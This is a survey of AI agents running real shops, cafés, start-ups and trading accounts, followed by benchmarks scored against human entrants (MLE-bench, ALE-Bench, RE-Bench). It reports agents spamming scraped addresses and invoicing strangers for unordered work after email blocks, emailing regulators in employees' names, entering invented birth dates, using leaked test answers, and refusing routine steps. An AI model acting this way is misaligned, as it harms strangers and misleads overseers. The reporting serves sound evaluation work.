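In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, who messaged it on Slack.

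The shop had real customers, but its supply side was partly staged. Andon Labs' employees restocked it for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool couldn't send real emails.

Claudius's balance fell from $1,000 to under $800, according to Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly*. The steepest drop came from buying many metal cubes and selling them at a loss, after one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others followed. Claudius often quoted prices without checking its costs, and it gave discount codes to people who argued for them. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

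Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. If the shop lost about $200, the $85 margin on that sale would have covered more than 40% of the loss. With sums this small, a few decisions can determine whether the shop makes a profit.

As in *Vending-Bench*, the agent sometimes became confused about its situation. It invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then decided that the episode had been an April Fool's joke and returned to normal within about a day.

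### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase in which Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop. The shop grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

Anthropic changed much more than the model:

- Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering.
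- New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before it answered a product request. Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes.
- A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets.
- A third agent designed and ordered custom clothing and other merchandise, much of which sold at a decent profit.

The chief executive probably didn't help much. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it denied. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of the chief executive.

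Many employees also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. That would have raised profits even with the old model, so the improvement doesn't measure how much better Sonnet 4.5 is than Sonnet 3.7.

Claudius still needed a lot of human help. People delivered the goods and filled the shelves, and Claudius had to check with a human before every purchase. Claudius and Seymour Cash were both ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

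Much of the progress was lost when Anthropic let a less friendly group of customers, journalists at the Wall Street Journal, test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. The agent started with $1,000 and at first needed human approval for its orders, but could later spend up to $80 on its own, according to Futurism's *King Claudius*. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt. The team in charge ended the trial after three weeks.

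### Seven machines under supervision

By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. More than 500 people had used them, and six language models had operated them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) reports over $14,000 in total sales but no meaningful profit for any agent, even though Andon Labs regularly intervened.

In one run, the agent's final balance partly reflected the judgement of the people supervising it. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders, and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. By its own count, it had taken orders that would cost about $493,000 to fill, for $40 in revenue. It then asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled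 the orders. Without that conversation, the run could easily have ended in bankruptcy.

Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal counteracted the steady flow of exploitative requests. Some reminders came from Andon Labs employees and others from well-meaning customers, so a shop's result depends on how many such customers it has.

### A store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

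In 2026 Andon Labs moved from offices to a retail store, signing a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run the store, which sells goods including snacks, candles and books. That budget would cover about 13 months of rent with nothing left for wages or stock, so the store needs a lot of sales to stay open.

Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, but that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. They therefore can't lose wages because of an agent's mistake. Andon Market's blog post *On Running a Real Business*, written in the agent's voice, describes dozens of daily decisions on suppliers, prices, orders and work schedules, most of them made without human input. The agent asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. This is the agent's own account, and a log of all decisions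 would be better evidence of how independently it works.

In August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and acted only after a reminder, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. The following month, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's impression that the shop had no customers and fast-growing losses, though one visit is weak evidence of a shop's usual trade. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, from the same month, also describes losses but adds that the employees are satisfied.

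The café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 with an AI agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, as its manager. Mona handled the permits, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two baristas, who make the coffee and take instructions over Slack. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports revenue of 44,000 kronor, or about $4,660, for the first two weeks.

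Some of the café's early business was unusual. One customer paid $952 for 300 free coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the first two weeks' revenue includes both deals, they made up 27% of it. Mona deserves credit for negotiating them, but a café can't count on such deals every fortnight. Other visitors came because an AI ran the café, and that attraction wears off.

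Mona handled ordering badly. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to buy from an expensive grocery delivery service instead. It placed ten orders with one supplier within 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees, and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to the post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf labelled "Hall of Shame". More seriously, Mona emailed city regulators in the names of two employees.

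In May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since it opened. Less than $5,000 was left of a budget of over $21,000, although much of the spending went on one-time set-up costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded revenue, even before rent, wages and ingredients.

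The table compares the human help in these shops.

| Shop | What humans did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Restocked, played the wholesaler | Loss |
| Project Vend, second phase | Restocked, approved purchases, stopped bad deals | Few weeks with a loss by the end |
| Andon Labs' seven machines (August 2025) | Restocked, helped with orders, intervened regularly | No meaningful profit |
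| San Francisco store | Staffed the shop, advised the agent on request | Loss as of September 2026 |
| Stockholm café | Made and served the coffee | Loss as of November 2026 |

The only shop that made regular profits was also closely supervised. It paid no rent on a shopfront, and its customers worked a few steps away. The comparison therefore can't show whether its profits came from better models, more help or an easier business.

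### Fifteen start-ups in 77 hours

A shop run by one agent can't be used to rank models. In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), an attempt to rank models by having three of them think up their own businesses and compete for the highest profit. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 per business.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a bank account, a debit card, a payment service, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agent could create other agents to help it. The agent could not contact strangers to sell them something. It had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

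All 15 lost money. The table lists each model's businesses from the smallest loss to the largest, with the number of sales in brackets.

| Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| Tacky & Bright: −$95 (0) | Exhibit Volume: −$18 (0) | Pine & Crew: −$130 (0) |
| Translated by Tomorrow: −$104 (1) | Shack Atlas: −$30 (0) | ClearLoad: −$265 (1) |
| Rescheck Desk: −$134 (4) | Nolan Drawing Office: −$64 (0) | Hearthwish: −$273 (0) |
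| Santa Picked Up: −$177 (4) | Jolly Take: −$81 (0) | Giltpost: −$303 (0) |
| Same Day Funeral Programs: −$503 (2) | Gathered Portrait: −$254 (0) | DayRun Print: −$311 (0) |
| **Average: −$203** | **Average: −$89** | **Average: −$256** |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour rule too literally. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) relays Andon Labs' explanation that Astra had concluded, more from pessimism than from data, that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. Leaving the $1,000 untouched would indeed have beaten all 15 businesses.

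Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and took in $697.91. Its revenue and losses add up to about $1,710 in spending, so it earned back 41 cents of every dollar it spent. Gemini 4 Neon earned back about 9 cents and Astra nothing. Ranked by the share of spending earned back, Fable 5.2 is clearly first, and the other two also switch places. Which measure is better depends on whether the agent could have earned more by continuing. If each further dollar of advertising would also have lost 59 cents, Fable 5.2 should have stopped sooner. If the early spending was needed to find out what sells, 77 hours was too short to judge it.

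Fable 5.2's most promising business was Rescheck Desk, which sold energy-code reports to builders applying for permits. It took in $316 and lost $134, so it earned back about 70% of its costs. The funeral business took in slightly more, $338, but spent about $840.

Every sale in the test came through Google Ads. Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At that rate, its eleven sales came from about 650 clicks. A 4% rate would have produced 26 sales from the same clicks and, at the same average price, about $1,640 in revenue, slightly less than Fable 5.2 spent. A better website could therefore have closed most of the gap between revenue and spending, but a profit would also have required cheaper advertising or higher prices.

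Fable 5.2 spent almost four times as much per business as Astra in MMM-Bench, but in *Vending-Bench 2* it placed only small orders and finished 12th. A model that seems cautious in one business may spend freely in another, so the two results don't provide a general rating of business skill.

The models also differed in how much they relied on people. The rules excluded human help, but Astra filed 21 requests for it and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Neon completed tasks that the other two passed to a human, partly by breaking rules that they followed. For example, it twice entered an invented birth date on a sign-up form, which Fable 5.2 refused to do.

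### Seven agents told to make money

*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, September 2026) describes another trial, with fewer rules. Seven models each got $300, a bank account, an email address and an unlocked Mac mini. They had 72 hours and were told to make as much money as they could, starting immediately.

None of the agents earned anything, apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Their combined balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20, an average loss of about $51 each. Astra lost more per business in MMM-Bench, but these agents started with less than a third as much money, and most of them slept more than half the time. Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

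The active models caused more trouble than the idle ones. Grok 4.5 set up a CV-rewriting service, collected hundreds of email addresses from job seekers' posts and sent them so many messages that one recipient complained publicly. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check the code of open-source projects. After email services blocked its messages, it sent 50 strangers invoices totalling $12,350 through a payment company, reasoning that these would be sure to arrive. Grok billed another $81 the same way. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and cancelled the invoices.

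If one stranger had paid Qwen's largest invoice, which was for $599, Qwen would have finished with a profit and probably won, and its score would have measured its willingness to bill people for work they never ordered. MMM-Bench prevents this by banning contact with strangers, but the ban also makes customers harder to find.

Bottleneck Labs paid about $2,800 for the models' computation, nearly eight times the roughly $360 the agents spent. The MMM-Bench results exclude computation costs, so the true losses there were higher than reported.

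Starting with an existing product did not make the task much easier. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier 24-hour trial in which the model took over a working iPhone app with 61 users. The app gained five users but no new revenue, and the model's cash fell from $350 to $250.50. Bottleneck Labs gives the full loss as $447, which presumably includes the cost of computation.

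### Trading accounts

A model that trades doesn't have to find customers, because a market always offers a price. In October and November 2025, Nof1, a company that develops AI for financial markets, ran Alpha Arena, in which six models each traded $10,000 of real money for about two and a half weeks. The models received the same price data and traded contracts on six cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin and Ether.

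These contracts, called perpetual futures, let a trader bet on a price rising or falling with a stake much smaller than the bet. With tenfold leverage, a trader who puts up $1,000 gains or loses as much as someone holding $10,000 of the currency. A 5% fall costs $500, half the stake. Leverage therefore makes traders' balances diverge quickly, even when their forecasts are equally good.

| Model | Approximate final balance | Return |
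|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,200 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,500 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,900 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | $5,500 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,300 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | $3,700 | −63% |

Together the models lost about 28% of their money. Bitcoin ended the period at roughly its starting price, so holding it would have beaten four of the six models. Qwen3 Max's win is weak evidence of trading skill because it comes from one account over a few weeks, and showing skill takes a much longer record.

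Nof1 followed this with a contest in trading US shares in November and December 2025. Its four versions differed in, for example, how much the models could borrow and whether they could see how their rivals were doing. A "mystery model" that turned out to be xAI's Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of about 12%. Four versions give more evidence than one, but they all ran during the same weeks, so one lucky bet on the market's direction could make money in all of them.

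Controlled studies use simulated money, so researchers can give every model the same prices without risking capital. *StockBench* (2025) gave models $100,000 to invest in 20 large US companies between March and June 2025. The researchers chose dates after the models' training data ended, because a model that had read about a share's later rise could appear to predict it. Buying all 20 shares and holding them gained about 0.4%. The best models gained about 2.5%, while GPT-5 did no better than holding. The best models' lead of about two percentage points over four months could easily disappear in another period.

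*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) followed live prices for 50 days instead of using old data. It tested 21 models on US shares and on Polymarket, where people bet on future events. A model's rank on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better chatbot answer, did not predict its trading results. Simulated orders don't move prices and may go through at prices that a real buyer couldn't get. This could matter a lot for thinly traded bets, though it matters little for a small stake in large companies.

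### Real money compared with a simulation

The main advantage of using real money is that designers don't have to guess how people behave. Nobody would have thought to add an onion contract or a newsroom full of persuasive journalists to *Vending-Bench*, but both exposed weaknesses that a manager must not have. An agent also can't profit from a bug in the simulator. It can still profit at other people's expense, as Qwen's invoices show, and doing so causes them real harm.

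A real business also has to find customers. Attracting buyers was the hardest part of MMM-Bench, but in *Vending-Bench 2*, where the best agents make large profits, buyers come to the machine without any advertising. This suggests that a high *Vending-Bench 2* balance is poor evidence that an agent could start a business from nothing.

Nobody can repeat a test in a real market under equal conditions. Andon Labs can run GPT-6 Astra through the same simulated year five times and publish a margin of ±$1,074 around its average. But there is only one Stockholm café, and a second model taking it over now would inherit Mona's reputation, the café's staff and a neighbourhood where the idea is no longer new. MMM-Bench has five businesses per model, but each sells something different, so the spread in their results mixes the quality of the idea, the quality of the work and luck, all in the run-up to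 Christmas.

Time is another limit. A simulated year takes far less than a year to run, but a test in a real café takes the full year, and newer models replace the one being tested in the meantime. Project Vend switched models at the start of its second phase and again during it. Switching makes sense for a business, but it means that no single model has a result that can be compared with others.

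These tests also lack good baselines for comparison. No human founder received $1,000 and 77 hours under MMM-Bench's rules, and most would probably lose money too, since a new business rarely earns back its first advertising spending within three days. The Stockholm café has no matching café with a human manager either. Its losses show that Mona hasn't succeeded, but without such a comparison nobody can tell how much of the failure is due to Mona and how much to the location, the rent or competing cafés. Trading has the clearest baseline, because anyone can calculate what holding the market would have earned over the same days.

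## Machine-learning and programming contests scored against human entrants

Unlike the tests with real businesses, contests have many human results, because hundreds or thousands of people have already attempted the same task. On Kaggle, entrants get labelled data, such as photographs of diseased leaves with the name of each disease, and build a model that predicts the missing labels in a test set. Kaggle scores the predictions and ranks the teams.

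### Turning old contests into a test

For *MLE-bench*, OpenAI's researchers chose 75 finished competitions from 586 they screened by hand. They rated 22 as low in complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting model training time. They rated 15 as high, meaning that a solution would take more than ten hours, and the other 38 as medium. The 22 low-complexity competitions also form a version called Lite, which costs less to run.

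Kaggle often keeps the test labels secret after a contest ends. In those cases the researchers made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually 10%. The agent trains on the rest and writes its predictions to a file. A grading program scores the file with the contest's metric and ranks it on the final human leaderboard.

Medals follow Kaggle's rules, which depend on the number of teams.

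| Teams | Bronze or better | Silver or better | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 places |
| 250–999 | Top 100 places | Top 50 places | Top 10 places plus 0.2% of teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 places plus 0.2% of teams |

A team therefore earns the same bronze medal for finishing in the top 40% of 250 teams as for finishing in the top 10% of 1,000.

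Suppose 2,000 teams compete to sort photographs and are scored by the percentage they sort correctly. In this invented example, the team in 14th place scores 94.78%, the team in 100th place 94.41% and the team in 200th place 94.20%.

1. The agent's model sorts 943 of 1,000 test photographs correctly, so it scores 94.3%.
2. On the old leaderboard, 150 teams did better, so the agent ranks 151st.
3. Gold goes to the top 14 places, silver to the rest of the top 100 and bronze to the rest of the top 200. The agent gets bronze.
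4. *AIRA_2* (2026) also converts the rank R among N entries into a percentile, (N − R) / (N − 1) × 100. Here that is 1,849 / 1,999, or 92.5%.

The agent would have won silver with two more correct photographs and no medal with two fewer. In a random sample of 1,000 photographs, chance typically moves the accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points, more than the gap between the bronze and gold thresholds. *AIRA_2* relies mainly on percentiles because medal thresholds amplify noise.

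### From 17% to over 60%

In the first results, from October 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of its attempts. It averaged seven golds per pass through the 75 contests, and a person needs five to become a Kaggle Grandmaster. The researchers cautioned against that comparison, partly because some contests never awarded medals on Kaggle and the agent could use newer methods than many entrants.

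The table shows some entries from the official leaderboard as of 15 April 2026.

| Harness | Model | Hours | Date of entry | Medal rate | Used leaked test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | Four models combined | 24 | February 2026 | 77.8% | Yes |
| LoongFlow | Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | February 2026 | 62.7% | Yes |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | February 2026 | 61.3% | Not reported |
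| PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | January 2026 | 61.3% | Not reported |
| PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | January 2026 | 52.0% | Not reported |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | December 2025 | 59.6% | Not reported |
| Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | October 2025 | 43.6% | Not reported |
| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | October 2024 | 17.1% | Not reported |

A few contests accidentally include the answers to their own test sets, and the developers of the top two entries noted that their agents used them. The highest medal rate among entries without such a note is 61.3%.

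The leaderboard has paused new submissions, according to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), so results for newer agents come from their developers' own papers. For example, *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (2026) reports 64.9% for Iris, a harness that ran Claude Opus 4.6 for 12 hours per contest.

### Harness, time and hardware

Famou-Agent gained 16 percentage points in less than three months with the same model and the same 24-hour limit, so the improvement must have come largely from the harness. The harness had already made a big difference in the first tests, where GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. AIDE, built for Kaggle contests, maintains a tree of candidate programs and keeps debugging and improving them until time runs out. The other two are general-purpose harnesses,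 and agents using them sometimes stopped within minutes.

The choice of harness still affects results in newer models. In *MLExpert* (2026), the small model Nex-N2.5-mini won medals in 47.0% of Lite attempts with a harness designed for this work and in 36.4% with Claude Code.

Agents also win more medals when they have more time. PiEvolve's medal rate rose from 52.0% to 61.3% when its time doubled from 12 to 24 hours. The agent in *ScienceFlow* (2026) had won medals in 35 of the 75 contests after four hours and in 54 by the end, counting the best of three runs. Counting the best of several runs raises the medal rate a lot. For example, o1-preview's rate doubled to 34.1% when a medal in any of eight attempts was enough.

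The leaderboard lists running time but not hardware, so it can't show how much of the rise since 2024 came from faster machines. The recommended machine has one Nvidia A10 graphics chip with 24 GB of memory. GPT-4o did just as well without this chip, and the researchers found no sign that it ever used a second one. Newer agents often run on much stronger machines. Those in *MLExpert* had an H200 chip, those in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) had an A100 with 80 GB, and one version of the agent in *AIRA_2* had eight chips.

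### What a human rank stands for

The human entrants and the agents worked under different conditions. People often had weeks or months, while agents get a day or less. Some other tests recruit experts and time them on the same tasks. People could submit up to five times a day and see a score each time, whereas agents in *MLE-bench* can only check whether their file is valid. People could also read code and discussions that other entrants shared before the deadline. Most agents don't get this material, though the one in *CoMind* (2025) does.

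Many entrants were probably casual. *Stranded Credentials* (2026) counts 444,698 participations by 197,561 people in 214 Kaggle contests with deadlines from 2018 to 2025, or about 2.3 per person. Beating the median entrant, as Iris did in 76.0% of its submissions, is therefore much less impressive than beating the median professional. Iris's medal rate is more informative, because a medal in a large contest requires beating at least 90% of the field.

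Agents can also use software and pretrained models that didn't exist when people entered the older contests. The agents in the first tests won medals in contests from 2013 to 2022 but rarely in later ones. The later contests are often harder too, so newer tools may explain only part of the difference.

The rebuilt test sets seem to make medals easier to win. *KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) compared medals on the rebuilt tests with medals on Kaggle's real ones, using 15 Lite contests for which Kaggle still accepts late submissions. It tested six combinations of harness and model, with one run each. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were 18 medals on the rebuilt tests and nine on the real ones. An agent won a medal on both versions of the same contest only three times. With single runs, luck could explain much of why agents medalled in different contests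 on the two sets of tests. But all six combinations did worse on the real tests, which suggests that the rebuilt ones make medals too easy to win.

Kulibaba and colleagues also tested agents on 11 contests from 2024 and 2025, where people and agents had nearly the same tools. No agent won a medal, and the best one beat only 14% of the human entrants. Most of the agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

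### Published solutions

Winning teams often publish their code and explain their methods, so a model may have read the solution to a contest during training. OpenAI's researchers looked for this in three ways:

- They measured GPT-4o's familiarity with each contest's page and its five most popular discussion posts, using the average probability that the underlying model assigned to each piece of text. Greater familiarity did not go with higher scores.
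- They rewrote all 75 contest descriptions to hide where they came from. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4% with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.
- They compared every medal-winning program with the top 50 public notebooks from the same contest, using a plagiarism detector. None passed the 60% similarity that would have triggered a review.

These are good reasons to think the first agents weren't copying code, but a model could still have borrowed a winning team's general strategy. The first two checks covered only GPT-4o, and the researchers made no guarantee about later models.

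Newer harnesses can find solutions more directly. According to Jin and colleagues, some search the web while they work, and others come with a library of advice drawn from Kaggle, often with no statement of whether the tested contests were removed from it. Removing them by name isn't enough, because many contests belong to a series, and entries in one can reuse code from another. A gold-medal notebook from the second AI Mathematical Olympiad contest, for example, reuses code from the winner of the first. Complaints about such practices were one reason for the pause in leaderboard submissions.

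Even without leaks, other people's solutions help agents a great deal. Jin and colleagues had an agent distil lessons from 148 contests, then tested them on 12 other contests whose solutions could not have influenced the lessons. The lessons more than doubled the average normalized score. This is fair, since human competitors also learn from old solutions, but comparing two agents with different libraries of lessons no longer measures skill alone. *AgentGA* (2026) recommends reading such results as a measure of how well a model performs with whatever public knowledge it has, not how well it solves each task from scratch.

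### Contests with no known best answer

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 "heuristic" contests from AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming competitions. Their problems are too hard for any program to find the best possible answer. In one contest, a program has two seconds to choose a fixed number of pickups and deliveries from a long list and plan a route between them on a grid. The shortest route wins. The contests last either about four hours or one to two weeks, and each has around 1,000 entrants.

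*AgentTime* (2026) notes that ALE-Bench's raw scores have no common range and that a lower score is better in at least one problem. ALE-Bench therefore converts an agent's rank in each contest into a performance rating similar to chess Elo ratings. Ratings usually fall between 0 and 3,500, and the human average is 1,260. AtCoder helped to build the benchmark and reproduce the original scoring, so the comparison with people is more direct than on *MLE-bench*.

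In 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini-high averaged a performance score of 1,520 after four hours of work per problem, which would put it in the top 22% of human contestants. AtCoder also gives each contestant an overall rating, and by that measure the model was in the top 12%. The overall rating overstates the model's ability because very good results raise it a lot and bad ones barely lower it. People with similar overall ratings reach a performance of 1,600 in 56% of their contests, but o4-mini-high did so in only 33%. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend using average performance instead of the overall rating.

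The harness again affects scores a lot. On ten of the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 903 with OpenHands and 1,879 with ALE-Agent, a harness that adds expert advice and tries about 1,000 programs per problem. ALE-Agent cost about $100 per problem, compared with $3 for OpenHands. ALE-Agent did much better in short contests (2,285) than in long ones (1,474). People can't try 1,000 programs in a four-hour contest, but they can work out more sophisticated methods in a two-week one.

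Imajuku and colleagues found little sign of contamination. The models did no worse on contests held after their training data ended, and a contest organizer who reviewed the 12 best programs found no copying.

Scores have since risen. In a re-scoring from November 2026, Dong and colleagues found five models that beat the median human on 39 of the 40 problems, although 73% of the models released after 2025 never matched the winner of any contest. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes an agent that outscored the human winner of a 2024 contest about drawing a polygon under certain constraints. Other researchers had already used that problem to test their own AI systems, so this win is weaker evidence than a win on a new problem.

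### Entering live contests

In a live contest, nobody has published the winning solution yet, and agents face the same test as people. *CoMind* reports results from eight Kaggle contests that were still running when its agent's predictions were submitted. Kaggle calculated the ranks, so no test set had to be rebuilt. But eight contests are a small sample, and, as with the real businesses, nobody can repeat the test later with a newer model. Entries also need the organizers' cooperation. AtCoder's rules, for example, forbid AI developers from taking part covertly.

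### When the medal and the metric diverge

The models an agent builds can keep improving after its medal rate reaches 100%. Even at much lower rates, the medal rate can barely change when the models improve a lot, because bronze and gold count equally. Iris and another harness, AIBuildAI, both used Claude Opus 4.6. Iris's medal rate was only slightly higher, at 64.9% compared with 63.1%, but it won gold in 39.1% of contests, compared with 25.8% for AIBuildAI.

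Gold medals have the same limitation. In one *MLE-bench* contest, entrants predict the strength of magnetic interactions between atoms, and the metric is based on the logarithm of their average error. The metric stops improving only when the error falls to a billionth. If an agent won gold with an average error of 0.1, it could halve that error 26 times before reaching the limit and still have the same medal. ALE-Bench's performance rating also depends on rank, so if an agent already in first place finds a shorter route, its raw score improves but its rating doesn't.

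In other contests, a tiny gain in score moves an entrant up hundreds of places. The *MLE-bench* maintainers list three Lite contests in which the top and median scores are almost the same. An agent could go from the middle of the field to a medal in these contests with very slightly better predictions or a lucky test set. The three contests make up 14% of the Lite score, and a medal in one of them counts as much as a medal that required a much better method.

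## RE-Bench: research engineering against timed human experts

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, built *RE-Bench* to compare agents with people more evenly than *MLE-bench* does. Agents and experts get the same tasks, and the hours each spends are counted. The benchmark, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues published in 2024, has seven environments in research engineering, the hands-on part of AI research. Its human results come from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, about ten attempts per environment.

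### Two environments and the scoring scale

In one environment, the task is to write a fast GPU kernel, a small program that runs directly on a graphics chip. The kernel computes running totals, so that the list 3, 1, 4 becomes 3, 4, 8. Each total depends on the one before it, but a graphics chip is fast only when thousands of its cores can work independently. A good solution splits the list into blocks, computes the running totals within every block at the same time, and then adds the sum of all earlier blocks to each total.

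In another environment, Scaling Law Experiment, the participant has to predict the best settings for a large training run. They can train only much smaller models and must work out from those how the best settings change with size. The code is fairly easy to write, but it is hard to decide which small models to train and how far to trust the pattern in their results.

Each environment comes with working but poor starting code, which scores 0. A strong reference solution, which participants don't see, scores 1. The formula is the same as for the human-normalized score, except that the starting code replaces random play and the reference solution replaces the human.

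In the environments that measure speed, the result is the logarithm of the running time, so each halving of the time adds the same amount to the score. Suppose the starting code takes 300 seconds and the reference solution takes 100. A program that takes 173 seconds scores 0.5, one that takes 50 seconds scores 1.63, and one that takes 25 seconds scores 2.26. The formula has no maximum, but the hardware limits how fast a program can run.

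Of the experts' attempts, 82% scored above 0, and 24% matched or beat the reference.

### Ahead at two hours, behind at 32

The main finding was that whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per environment, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

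Agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as people, so they had results while an expert was still reading the code. Their knowledge also helped, and one agent wrote a faster kernel than any expert. But agents gained much less from extra time than experts did.

*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) describes this as a general pattern. An agent can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. There are few tasks it can do only at a higher cost, so extra spending stops helping quite suddenly.

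This also answers a question METR (2026) raises: if an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, why not run it twice for twice the gain? METR suggests that an agent finds only certain types of improvement, so the first run finds most of them and leaves little for the second.

### Many short attempts instead of one long one

An agent with eight hours can split them into sixteen half-hour attempts and keep the best one. Researchers call this best-of-k, where k is the number of attempts. Wijk and colleagues used it to compare agents and experts given the same total time.

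In an invented example, an agent's half-hour run scores 0 in 80% of cases, 0.6 in 15% and 1.0 in 5%, for an average of 0.14. An expert scores 0.1 after two hours, and the expert's full eight-hour attempt is equally likely to end at 0.5, 0.9 or 1.3.

| Total time | Agent | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Best of 4 runs: 0.43 | Part of one attempt: 0.10 |
| 8 hours | Best of 16 runs: 0.81 | One attempt: 0.90 |
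| 32 hours | Best of 64 runs: 0.98 | Best of 4 attempts: 1.22 |

The agent's eight-hour figure is the average best score from 16 runs. The chance that at least one run gets the top score of 1.0 is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. In another 41% of cases the best run scores 0.6, and in the remaining 3% every run fails. The average is 0.56 × 1.0 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about 0.81.

Repeated runs make a rare success likely, so they help the agent a lot at first. They can't lift its score above 1.0, because no single run scores higher. The experts' curve crosses the agent's because some of their attempts are better than anything the agent produces. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast episode with METR's Neev Parikh, reports the same pattern in the real results. Keeping the best of several independent runs made the agents look much better, but it didn't bring them up to the level of the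 top experts.

The experts' 32-hour result may even be too low, because it combines separate eight-hour attempts by people who each started from scratch. One person working for 32 hours would learn the task only once and could build on the first day's work.

Best-of-k also needs a reliable score for each attempt, because otherwise it picks the attempt with the luckiest measurement. When METR later asked GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to speed up a training program, both seemed to make progress, but repeated measurements of their final programs showed no improvement.

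### From 1% to 97% on a pass mark

In 2025 METR made *RE-Bench* part of its time-horizon measure, which estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an agent's success rate falls to 50%. The measure requires pass-or-fail results, so METR converted each score using a pass mark based on human performance.

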